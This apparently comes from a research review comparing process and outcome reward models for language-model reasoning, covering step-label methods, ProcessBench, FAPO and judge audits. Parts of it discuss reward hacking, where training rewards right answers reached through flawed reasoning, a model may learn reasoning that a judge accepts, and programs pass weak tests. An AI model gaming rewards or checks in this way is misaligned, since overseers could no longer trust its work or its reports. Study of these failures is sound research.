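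The PRM's lead disappeared in beam search, where the reward model scores unfinished solutions and only the best ones are continued. With a sampling budget of 100, the PRM reached 58.0% on MATH and the ORM 58.1%. On a set of Chinese college-entrance problems, they reached 39.0% and 40.2%. Beam search depends on picking the partial solutions most likely to reach a correct answer, which is what an ORM's labels train it to predict. This is why the PRM had no advantage here, although one might expect its advantage to be largest on unfinished solutions.

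Combining the two kinds of label can also help. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that adding outcome supervision to the conditional reward model of Zhang and colleagues raised its average best-of-N accuracy from 72.1% to 73.4%, across solutions from six models. A new method for combining the two kinds of supervision reached 74.4%. *SAPO* (2026) reports that a step verifier had a clearer advantage on code than on mathematics. Over SAPO's repeated rounds of training, the ORM's accuracy tended to peak and then decline.

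### Outcome verifiers outside mathematics

A PRM trained on mathematics is of limited use in other domains. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in law, a mathematical PRM improved on a majority vote by only 1.3%, while a PRM trained on many subjects improved on it by 7.9%. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that on data-analysis tasks, the performance of a 72-billion-parameter mathematical PRM fell from 31.3% to 29.1% when the number of solutions it had to choose from rose from 8 to 16.

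The broadest comparison goes against step labels. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) tested discriminative ORMs and PRMs, which output a score directly, and generative ones, which first write out a check of the solution.

In mathematics, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, as in 2023. This test used PRM800K, and the ORM's labels recorded whether people had found every step correct, ignoring the final answer. The test therefore nearly repeats the error-location comparison with human labels. However, it may disadvantage the ORM because PRM800K contains so many wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues had considered PRM800K alone unsuitable for training an ORM for that reason.

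The results were different on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subjects, including law, history and engineering. Each verifier chose among 16 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is right 50.3% of the time with a single attempt.

| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.2% |
| Discriminative ORM | 65.4% |
| Discriminative PRM | 65.6% |
| Generative ORM | 70.0% |
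| Generative PRM | 64.3% |

The discriminative verifiers tied, and the generative ORM beat all the other verifiers. It needed about a hundred times as much computing time per solution as the discriminative verifiers. The generative ORM also came first on graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal questions, it beat the generative PRM on one model's solutions and roughly matched it on another's.

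Errors in the step labels are one likely reason. The labels came from the data of Zeng and colleagues, where a language model with access to the right answer labelled the steps, and such a model makes mistakes. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped step labels in PRM800K, the discriminative PRM's accuracy fell sharply. The experiment on 14 subjects therefore compared answer labels with machine-made step labels, and step labels from human experts might have produced better results.

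Data filtering further handicapped the generative PRM. Both generative verifiers learned from checks written by another model, and the team kept only checks that agreed with the labels. An ORM check had to agree only on the final verdict, but a PRM check had to agree on every step up to the first error. This stricter filter removed many long solutions and left the PRM with 94,156 training examples, compared with 171,780 for the ORM. Relaxing the filter or relabelling the steps with a stronger model did not improve the results, so something else must also be limiting the generative PRM.

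### Long solutions and recovered errors

Lee and colleagues think the length of solutions is part of the problem. If a PRM multiplies its step scores, the errors in their logarithms add up. Under the team's assumptions, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the whole score is at least

(σ² − 2kρ)·T,

where T is the number of steps, σ² is the average variance of the error per step, and errors can partly cancel only between steps at most k apart, by an amount limited by ρ. With σ² = 0.01 and no cancellation, the typical error is at least 0.2 for a four-step solution and 1.0 for a 100-step one, enough to put the score off by a factor of 2.7. The corresponding bound for an ORM doesn't grow with T.

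The theorem is weaker support than it seems. The ORM's bound stays constant as solutions get longer because the team assumes that the variance of its error stays constant, but long solutions may well be harder for an ORM too. The proof also multiplies step scores, whereas the experiments took their minimum. Still, the PRMs got considerably worse relative to the ORMs as solutions grew longer, whatever the cause.

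Recovered errors are a more convincing explanation. Like the weakest-link rule, PRM training usually treats every step after the first error as wrong, even if the model later fixes it. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions have a wrong step and a right answer. The PRMs were particularly poor at predicting that these answers were right, and larger PRMs were worse than smaller ones.

Lee and colleagues treat all of these solutions as recoveries, but the labels show only that a step was wrong and the final answer was right. Some may be flawed positives, which never correct the error. A low score for a flawed positive is correct if the user wants a valid argument, but a test that grades final answers will always count that score as a mistake. Such a test therefore favours ORMs on the solutions where the two kinds of supervision disagree.

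### What the verifier reads and how its scores combine

Some comparisons that resemble tests of step labels instead vary what the verifier reads. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), language models judged their own answers after reading either the full reasoning or only the final answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model judged better with the full reasoning in mathematics (91.8 against 72.9), code (95.7 against 84.4) and science (73.4 against 48.3), but better with only the final answer in instruction following (81.6 against 72.3). The paper explains this exception by suggesting that a judge gives credit for a plan in the reasoning even when the output doesn't follow it. For example, the reasoning may contain a plan for exactly three bullet points while the output has four. An ordinary ORM also reads the full solution, so this result does not show the effect of training on step labels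 instead of final-answer labels.

In *ViLBench*, Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) prompted seven vision-language models to score each step of a solution, then compared ranking solutions by the last step's score with ranking them by all the scores. Using only the last step was better on four of five benchmarks, but by just 0.3 points on average. Using all the steps was better by 1.7 points on the fifth, which asks about everyday photographs. Averaging the scores of the last two or four steps worked best on the two benchmarks where the team tried it.

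For agents, the choice of unit also determines when a verifier can intervene. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used the same verifier to choose single actions and complete solutions. Success on the customer-service benchmark TauBench rose from 48.7% to 55.7% when the verifier chose among nine possible actions at each step. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, where it chose among complete solutions, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 90.0%. The tasks differ, so these figures don't show which unit is better. Only a verifier that scores actions in advance could stop an agent from doing something it can't undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

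## Experiments with step labels estimated from final answers

Human annotators are slow and expensive, so many process reward models (PRMs) learn from step labels that a program derives from final answers. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the program counts how many of the endings reach the right answer. The results are called Monte Carlo step labels because they are estimated by random sampling. They measure how often the model reaches the right answer from a step, which is different from whether the step is correct.

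### How the labels work

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, a model called the completer reads the problem and the solution up to and including that step, then writes N endings. If c of them reach the right answer, the step gets

hard label = 1 if c ≥ 1, otherwise 0, or soft label = c/N.

The team labelled about 440,000 solutions, using eight completions per step. A ten-step solution therefore takes 80 completions. The pooling methods described earlier avoid this computation.

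Suppose a step contains an error, but three of the eight completions correct it and reach the right answer. The hard label is 1, which trains the PRM to treat the step as correct, and the soft label is 0.375. Now suppose a step on a very difficult problem is sound, but the completer can't solve the problem and all eight completions fail, so both labels are 0. No cut-off on the number of successful completions can label both steps correctly, because the wrong step has the higher count.

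Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, give examples of a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels scoring a wrong step too high and a correct step too low. The PRM gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treats 481 as prime (481 is 13 × 37), and only 40.3 to a correct conversion of the base-3 number 212 to 23 in base 10.

Each completion finishes a solution from a given step, and the program grades only the final answer. The step label summarizes eight such grades, so it still measures outcomes even though it is attached to a step. Unlike a single outcome label, an average over eight endings doesn't depend on only one ending. But the average estimates the completer's chance of success from that point, which is the Q-function from the theory of step rewards. A stronger completer recovers from more errors, and a weaker one fails after more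 sound steps, so the same step can get different labels from different completers.

Sampling more completions doesn't make hard labels more accurate. If a completer recovers from some error 5% of the time, the chance that at least one completion succeeds, and the wrong step is therefore labelled correct, is 19% with four completions, 34% with eight and 96% with 64. *Math-Shepherd* checked hard labels against 160 hand-labelled steps from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and found that they were right 86% of the time with four completions and less often with more. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven completers with human labels on competition problems from PRM800K and found agreement of only 61.0% to 66.5%.

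The first results were still good. Each method selected an answer from 256 solutions that a 70-billion-parameter model generated for each MATH problem. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM reached 44.5% accuracy, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model (ORM) and 39.4% for a majority vote. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM also beat a PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K, but its training set was four times as large and came from models more like the one that generated the test solutions. All of these comparisons measured only whether the final answers were correct.

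### A benchmark for finding errors

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests the correctness of the steps directly. The team collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, with equal numbers of right and wrong final answers. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first error in each solution, if they found one. Three people read each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The team discarded the roughly 30% of solutions for which no three annotators agreed, so the benchmark covers only errors that experts can agree on.

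The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, so a PRM that accepts every solution scores low. One model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data accepted 95.0% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but found the error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 7.7.

### Three kinds of label compared

That model comes from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), by the same Qwen team at Alibaba. The team first built a PRM in the usual way, using about 500,000 problems, with six to eight solutions per problem and eight completions per step. With hard labels, this PRM did slightly worse than a majority vote at choosing among eight solutions (65.5% against 66.2%), and it scored 40.2 on ProcessBench.

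To find out why, the team trained PRMs on three kinds of label: Monte Carlo labels, labels from a judge (the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct), and human labels from PRM800K. The first two kinds covered the same 860,000 solutions. In the table below, the best-of-8 figures are averages over seven test sets, and the last column is the share of ProcessBench's flawed positives (right answers with a wrong step) in which the PRM located the error.

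| Step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 | Flawed positives caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 3.8% |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 22.2% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 26.2% |
| Human | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 38.2% |

The comparison between the judge's labels and the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels is the cleanest, since only the labels differ. Training on the judge's labels improved the score for finding errors by 6.4 points. Human labels gave a larger improvement with less than a third of the data, but they were for different solutions, all to MATH problems, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. The PRM trained on them also scored 44.3 on the much harder Omni-MATH, so its advantage wasn't limited to familiar problems. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning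 State Propagation* also reports a very low F1 for a PRM trained on pseudo-labels (inferred labels used in place of annotation), and concludes that process annotations remain particularly important for this benchmark.

Best-of-8 accuracy barely differed between the three kinds of label, and their order was reversed when the Qwen team used its own Monte Carlo data. That order depends on how the step scores are aggregated. The table above uses their product, and the team also tried the minimum and the last score.

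| Step labels | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (860,000) | 64.1% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| Model judge | 65.6% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Human | 65.6% | 64.9% | 64.7% |

When a solution is scored by its lowest step score, the Monte Carlo PRM falls from first to last. Zhang and colleagues explain that multiplying the scores or taking the lowest makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is correct. But a Monte Carlo score estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct, so the last score already takes the whole solution into account. Suppose a sound four-step solution scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 because the problem was hard until the last step settled it. The product is 0.125, which penalizes the solution three times for the same difficulty.

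An ORM also makes forecasts. When the team had a 72-billion-parameter ORM score each partial solution separately, it got 38.9 on ProcessBench, against 31.5 for the original *Math-Shepherd* PRM. The comparison isn't fair, because the ORM was about ten times larger, but it shows that process labels of this kind don't guarantee better error-finding than outcome labels.

### Why best-of-N favours tolerant models

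The Qwen team suspected that the best-of-8 test itself was part of the problem. They sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, randomly picked some with correct final answers, and checked the steps by hand. The share with a process error rose steeply with problem difficulty, as it had among the correct-answer solutions in ProcessBench.

| Correct-answer solutions with a process error | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
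|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, hand audit | 5.1% | 11.9% | 27.4% | 43.4% |
| ProcessBench, twelve models | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |

A PRM that judges steps correctly gives low scores to solutions that reach the right answer through an invalid step, and best-of-N evaluation penalizes it for this. Suppose an Omni-MATH problem has eight candidate solutions, of which two reach the right answer through an invalid step and six reach a wrong answer. A strict PRM gives all eight low scores. If its choice among them is close to random, it picks a right answer about a quarter of the time. A PRM that overlooks the invalid steps in the first two solutions but notices the errors in the other six picks a right answer every time. The strict PRM is not penalized if one of the solutions with the right answer has fully sound steps, because it can pick that one. The bias should therefore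 be worst on hard problems, where sound solutions are rare.

Developers who pick PRMs by best-of-N accuracy will tend to select for this tolerance. Zhang and colleagues also cite where PRMs put their lowest score as evidence. In four open PRMs, it fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in 42% to 55% of the selected solutions, compared with about 18% for the team's own finished models. They interpret this as PRMs turning into ORMs. But the two lowest shares, 9.1% and 9.8%, both belong to PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, which fits that interpretation less neatly. The table of flawed positives caught is better evidence because it measures tolerance directly.

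### Keeping only the labels that a judge confirms

The Qwen team's remedy was a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge's labels place the first error at the same step. The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on them scored 46.3 on ProcessBench, close to the 46.5 from training on all 860,000 with the judge's labels. The PRM trained on the filtered solutions had a best-of-8 accuracy of 65.7%.

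The filter had a much larger effect on a bigger dataset, and there the choice between hard and soft labels began to matter.

| Training data | Hard labels, ProcessBench | Soft labels, ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million, unfiltered | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| 1.5 million, after the filter | 66.5 | 49.3 |

Without the filter, adding more data had not raised the score above the 40.1 reached with 860,000 solutions. With the filter, best-of-8 accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% for hard labels and didn't change for soft ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that soft labels make the training target less clear, because a correct step gets a label below 1 whenever the completer makes a mistake later. Before filtering, the errors in both kinds of label were probably large enough to hide the difference.

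A stricter cut-off could not replace the judge. When the team counted a step as correct only if all eight completions succeeded, the ProcessBench score fell from 40.2 to 29.5. A high cut-off catches more wrong steps, but it also marks correct steps as wrong on every problem that is difficult for the completer.

In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite side of this trade-off on problems with images. Their dataset had 16 completions per step, and steps from which only a few completions succeeded were often errors that had a hard label of correct. They left these labels unchanged and ranked whole solutions, favouring those that mixed wrong steps with reliably successful ones. For one model, training on the top-ranked 10% of 565,000 solutions worked as well as training on all of them.

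The team's final PRMs, trained with the consensus filter and hard labels, scored 73.5 at 7 billion parameters and 78.3 at 72 billion. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that the smaller one also caught 53.9% of the flawed positives, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on human labels and at most 28% for other teams' open PRMs. These gains depend on a capable judge. Once it has checked every step, Monte Carlo labels serve mainly to remove its mistakes.

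### Repairs without a large judge

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to clean Monte Carlo labels using only the completer. They first compared its labels with the human marks in ProcessBench. The labels put the first error in the wrong place for 51.8% of solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as completer and 56.2% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Labels that put the error too early were concentrated on problems the completer usually fails. With the Qwen completer, labels that put the error too late were concentrated on problems the completer usually solves, where it can repair a mistake.

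Their method therefore starts by measuring the completer's self-confidence s, the share of its own attempts at a problem that succeed, and drops the problems where s is low. Just before the estimated first error, where labels are least certain, it replaces the hard label with

min(1, (c/N)/s).

If three of eight completions after a step succeed and s, the completer's success rate from scratch, is 0.8, the label is 0.47, because the step has roughly halved the completer's chances. If s is 0.3, the label is 1, because the completer does at least as well after the step as from scratch. The label resembles the advantage in reinforcement learning, but uses a ratio instead of a difference.

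By the team's measure, the share of wrong labels fell to 29.4% for the Qwen completer and 19.1% for the Llama one. Some of that probably comes from leaving out the hard problems. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on 101,000 solutions labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter completer scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, and one trained on 197,000 solutions from three completers scored 59.1. Both are above the 56.5 of the PRM trained on human labels. (The paper's headline gain of 39.2 points starts from the untrained base model acting as a judge, which scored 19.9, and not from a PRM with ordinary Monte Carlo labels.)

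The lead over human labels came from the easier problems. On OlympiadBench, the larger version scored 45.9, against 50.7 for the PRM trained on human labels, and accepted only 47.8% of the fully sound solutions, against 87.3%. In a small check, it caught 15 of 20 calculation errors but 9 of 20 logical ones. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that flawed positives remain in their data, because they treat every step of a solution with a right answer as correct.

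Xie and colleagues addressed recoveries directly by having a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, check whether each successful completion explicitly corrects the step in question. Completions that do so count as failures for that step. In the example with three recoveries out of eight, the success count would drop to zero and the hard label would correctly become "wrong". The method does not help with errors that cancel out without an explicit correction, or with the sound step from which no completion reached the right answer.

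To address those remaining errors, the team used the PRM to revise its own training labels. After each round of training, the PRM scored every step again, and its score replaced the label wherever the two differed by more than a threshold. The threshold fell from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 over three rounds.

| Training labels (128,000 solutions) | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 30.4 | 71.5% |
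| With recoveries removed | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| With relabelling as well | 57.4 | 75.9% |

A majority vote reached 75.8% on the same best-of-8 test, so the last row shows almost no improvement over voting, despite a large improvement in finding errors. The relabelling also needs more justification. Xie and colleagues argue that few wrong labels remain once the recoveries are removed, but in their own check against human labels, the corrected labels were right only about 70% of the time. A PRM that revises labels with that accuracy could reinforce its own mistakes, although the ProcessBench scores suggest that it mostly didn't in this case.

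### When the chance of success is the right target

All of these repairs assume that labels should indicate whether a step is correct. The earlier beam-search results suggest that the chance of reaching the right answer may be more useful for search. Suppose one partial solution has no errors but leads to a calculation that the model gets right 5% of the time, while another contains a slip that the model later corrects 60% of the time. A search for the right answer should continue the second, but a teacher marking the two, or a user who needs a valid proof, should prefer the first.

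Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, take this view and treat the chance of success V as the quantity to learn. By that standard, 0.375 is a reasonable label for the wrong step with three recoveries. The soft label is right on average, and its only error is sampling noise, with variance

V(1 − V)/N.

When a step's true value is V = 0.5 and the estimate uses N = 8 completions, the typical error is 0.18, which is large enough to confuse a good partial solution with a mediocre one. No other unbiased estimate from the same eight completions has a smaller variance, so the team also uses completions from the next step. A step's value is the average value of the steps that can follow it, so a weighted average of the two estimates is still unbiased. In a simulation, this reduced the variance about as much as adding two completions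 to the original eight would have, without any extra sampling. With one 7-billion-parameter model, it raised best-of-32 accuracy on 500 MATH problems by 2.2 points.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the Qwen team's paper and the main case against Monte Carlo labels, also concedes that correctness scores alone may not be enough to guide search. An appendix describes a search that generated eight candidates for each step and kept the one that the PRM scored highest. With the 72-billion-parameter PRM, the search reached 66.6%, about the same as the 66.5% reached by using an ORM to choose among eight complete solutions. The paper notes that a correct step may still not lead to a solution, and suggests combining correctness scores with forecasts of success.

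A search guided only by the predicted chance of reaching a right answer will also follow invalid routes to it, since some of the completions behind the labels reach right answers through flawed reasoning. The labels go out of date as the model improves, because its chance of success from a given step changes. A developer who keeps training the model has to run the completions again, whereas a correct label for whether the step is valid stays correct.

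## Audits of how often training on answers rewards flawed reasoning

Measuring how many of the solutions that RLVR rewards contain invalid steps requires reading the reasoning. The 2022 study of GSM8K and the Qwen team's hand audit did this for finished models. Newer audits track models during training, which can show whether rewarding correct answers makes flawed reasoning more or less common.

### Flawed positives before and during training

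*FAPO* includes the most detailed of these audits. Ding and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B solve problems from DAPO-Math, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They then used Qwen3-32B to check the solutions that reached the right answer. It found invalid reasoning, such as guessed answers and skipped arguments, in 20% to 40% of them.

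The team also grouped problems by how often a model solved them. Flawed positives were most common on problems the model rarely solved and much less common on those it usually solved. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLVR, accuracy rose steadily but the share of flawed positives stayed near 30%, although the pattern across problems suggests that it should fall as accuracy rises.

Both observations could be true if the model keeps learning to solve harder problems during training. Suppose that at first all the right answers come from easy problems, and 30% of them have flawed reasoning. Later, that share falls to 15% on the easy problems, but half of the right answers now come from newly solved hard problems, where the share is 45%. The overall share is still 30%, even though reasoning on the easy problems has improved. Distinguishing this from a model whose reasoning isn't improving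 would require figures for the same problems over time.

Ding and colleagues trained a model with flawed positives, solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, given the same reward as wrong answers. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose more slowly at first than under ordinary RLVR but ended clearly higher. Their explanation is that a model that can't yet solve a problem properly still learns something from flawed positives, but once it can produce sound solutions, rewarding flawed ones equally limits its improvement.

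### A penalty that changes with progress

FAPO (Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization) is designed to keep the early benefit of rewarding flawed positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, while avoiding the later harm. A sound solution with the right answer receives a reward of 1, a wrong answer receives −1, and a flawed positive receives 1 − λ. By default, the penalty λ is 1, so a flawed positive receives 0.

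Let s be the share of sound solutions in a group and w the share with wrong answers, so that the remaining 1 − s − w are flawed positives. The mean reward is

s + (1 − λ)(1 − s − w) − w.

GRPO discourages a flawed positive when its reward, 1 − λ, is below this mean. Collecting terms gives (1 − λ)(s + w) < s − w, which is the same as

s/w > 2/λ − 1.

At λ = 1, training therefore discourages flawed positives once sound solutions outnumber wrong ones, regardless of how many flawed positives there are. The table shows the advantages for two groups of eight solutions.

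| Group | Kind of solution | Ordinary GRPO | With λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sound, 2 flawed, 4 wrong | Sound | +1.00 | +1.51 |
| | Flawed | +1.00 | +0.30 |
| | Wrong | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong | Sound | +0.58 | +0.90 |
| | Flawed | +0.58 | −0.30 |
| | Wrong | −1.73 | −1.51 |

GRPO computes a separate mean for each problem, so the change that Ding and colleagues describe as a shift between two stages of training happens one problem at a time. Late in training, a flawed solution to a hard problem can still be reinforced while a flawed solution to an easy one is discouraged. The penalty also provides a signal when all the answers are right. If two of eight solutions with right answers are flawed, ordinary GRPO makes no update, while FAPO favours the six sound ones.

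Running Qwen3-32B on every solution would be too slow, so the team trained a 4-billion-parameter detector on Qwen3-32B's judgements. The detector added less than 20% to training time. For the main comparison, the team trained Qwen2.5-32B with and without the penalty. The last two columns of the table below give the share of right-answer solutions that Qwen3-32B judged flawed.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed, ordinary | Flawed, FAPO |
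|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |
| AMC | 85.0% | 91.6% | | |
| MATH | 72.8% | 74.6% | | |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 28.6% | 33.6% | | |

Accuracy improved on all six benchmarks, including code, although all the training problems were math. The share of flawed reasoning hardly changed on GPQA-Diamond, where questions are multiple choice and guesses are often right.

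The fall in flawed solutions is less certain than the gain in accuracy. Qwen3-32B was used both to train the detector and to measure the fall, so the FAPO-trained model may partly have learned to produce solutions that Qwen3-32B accepts. The team also checked 60 right-answer solutions from each model by hand and found 15 flawed after ordinary training and 9 after FAPO. This difference is in the same direction, but it could be chance in samples this small.

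The default penalty didn't score best. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.1 without a penalty, 34.6 with the turning point at s/w = 2, 36.8 at the default of 1, and 39.6 at 1/2. The formula gives λ = 4/3 for the last setting, so a flawed positive receives a reward of −1/3. That setting discourages flawed positives earlier than the default does, so the results don't establish how much early tolerance is useful.

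### Counting only right answers with sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues are more optimistic about training on answers alone. They started from earlier results on Pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of K sampled solutions has the right answer. RLVR raises Pass@K when K is 1, but the base model without RLVR often catches up when K is large. Some researchers concluded that RLVR only makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already produce. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's extra successes were lucky.

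Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a solution only if the answer is right and a judge also approves the chain of thought (the written reasoning). If D of G sampled solutions meet both conditions, the score for that problem is the chance that K solutions drawn from the G include at least one of the D. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, checked each solution several times.

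On AIME 2024 and 2025, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its RLVR-trained version on Pass@K, but the trained version stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to K = 1,024. The difference was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC, where the base model already found sound solutions within a few tries. The trained version showed no gain on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

Wen and colleagues also ran RLVR and found that the share of correct answers whose reasoning the judge approved rose from the first steps. This differs from the flat 30% in *FAPO*, but the two runs used different models and judges. After about 180 steps, Wen and colleagues' model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those solutions still had flawed reasoning.

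GRPO can favour sound reasoning without step labels because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. In the earlier example, half the solutions were sound, and the success rates were 90% for sound solutions and 30% for flawed ones, so flawed positives make up 25% of all right answers. If training raises the share of sound solutions to 80% and the success rates stay the same, flawed positives fall to about 8% of right answers.

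The success rates may change during training, though. Wen and colleagues expect unsound reasoning to succeed less often, but a model could also get better at shortcuts. If the success rate of unsound solutions rose from 30% to 60% in the example, flawed positives would be 14% of right answers instead of 8%. Wen and colleagues accept that RLVR can reinforce a bad habit from pretraining if it happens to produce right answers. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that, on problems classed as "unlearnable", GPT-5-mini's scores for the reasoning behind right answers stayed low throughout training.

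### An audit without a language-model judge

A program can check the reasoning steps if the task is formal enough. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on artificial logic puzzles, in which the model picks the statement that follows from a list of facts and rules. The reward depended only on the choice. Training with this reward raised accuracy from 34% to 90%, while rewards unrelated to correctness left it near 34%.

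The team then used a theorem prover to check every plain assertion in 1,768 solutions with right answers. Of about 89,000 assertions, 94.6% followed from the puzzle's facts. In 89.4% of the solutions, the model's earlier assertions were enough to prove the final answer. The remaining 10.6% is an upper bound on unsupported answers, because the check also rejects some valid arguments that skip steps or work by elimination.

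This is good evidence that rewarding answers can produce mostly sound reasoning. It doesn't measure how much the reasoning improved, because the reported audit has no figures for the model before training. With about 50 assertions per solution, an error rate of 5.4% means nearly three false assertions in an average solution. The puzzles also favour sound reasoning because, unlike ordinary mathematics problems, they are designed to leave few shortcuts to the answer.

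### How judges fail

CoT-Pass@K depends on a judge that can recognize flawed reasoning when the answer is right. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this by damaging 720 correct solutions in four ways. They changed one number in the middle, deleted the last quarter of the reasoning, changed only the final answer, or replaced every occurrence of the right answer with the same wrong one. Three judges, using the original instructions, read both the correct solutions and the damaged copies.

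| Solutions accepted | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-solution | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Wrong final answer | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the reasoning had no measurable effect on acceptance. The two larger judges rejected most wrong final answers, but accepted more of them when the reasoning matched the wrong answer. The original judge accepted most wrong answers whether or not the reasoning matched.

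Despite these test results, the judges may still catch some invalid arguments. A single altered number in a solution of thousands of tokens can look like a typo, and the team did not check by hand whether later steps used the altered number. The judges also rejected many real solutions. Qwen3.6 approved 61.6% of the solutions with correct answers from older Qwen2.5 models and 94.8% of those from newer models. At K = 64, the gap between Pass@K and CoT-Pass@K was 19.7 points for the older models and 4.1 for the newer ones. The newer models may reason better or write in a way that judges are more likely to approve.

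The finding weakens the case made by Wen and colleagues but doesn't overturn it. If the judge had accepted everything, CoT-Pass@K would have equaled Pass@K, and the base model would have caught up on both. Something in the base model's solutions led the judge to reject them, but its instructions also counted missing steps as errors, so the reason could have been brevity or invalid logic. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a measure without a judge, which counts a problem as solved only if a chosen share of the attempts succeed. This gives lucky answers less weight, but a shortcut that works reliably still gets full credit.

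More capable judges have the same difficulty. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, collected solutions with valid answers but deliberately broken reasoning. They removed a premise from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or substituted a circular argument. GPT-5 recognized 51.6% of these solutions as flawed, and the best of the nine models, Claude Fable 5, recognized 83.4%. When the answer was also wrong, all nine recognized at least 97% of flawed solutions. Many of the models solved the problem themselves, saw that the answers matched, and overlooked or excused the bad reasoning. In open models, altering the internal representation of the final answer often reversed the verdict, which shows that the answer influences the judgement.

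Models had the most trouble detecting deleted steps, and people did little better than chance on this flaw. Overall, 195 people recognized 74.5% of the broken solutions to grade-school problems. Some of the disagreement may be over how much a solution can leave out, even though the graders had instructions and examples.

Smaller judges can have the opposite fault of flagging too many sound solutions. Ding and colleagues tested models on solutions with correct answers whose reasoning experts had labeled. Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught 97.9% of the flawed solutions, but only 69.4% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. It also flagged harmless details such as unsimplified fractions. If it performed the same on training solutions, it would flag about 40% of them when 28% were flawed. Qwen3-32B caught 90.8% of the flawed solutions, and 85.1% of its flags were correct, so it would flag about 30%.

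This gives some support to the 30% figure in *FAPO*, though a training run may contain flaws that the benchmark doesn't. Shares of flawed reasoning can't be compared directly between audits that used different judges. Changes over time under the same judge are more informative, unless the model is also learning to produce flawed reasoning that the judge accepts.

### Wrong programs that pass their tests

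Zhang's preregistered July 2026 study of code, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, avoids some of these problems because Zhang could run the rewarded programs. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. One version earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing about a hundred automatically generated tests. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated each version with five random seeds.

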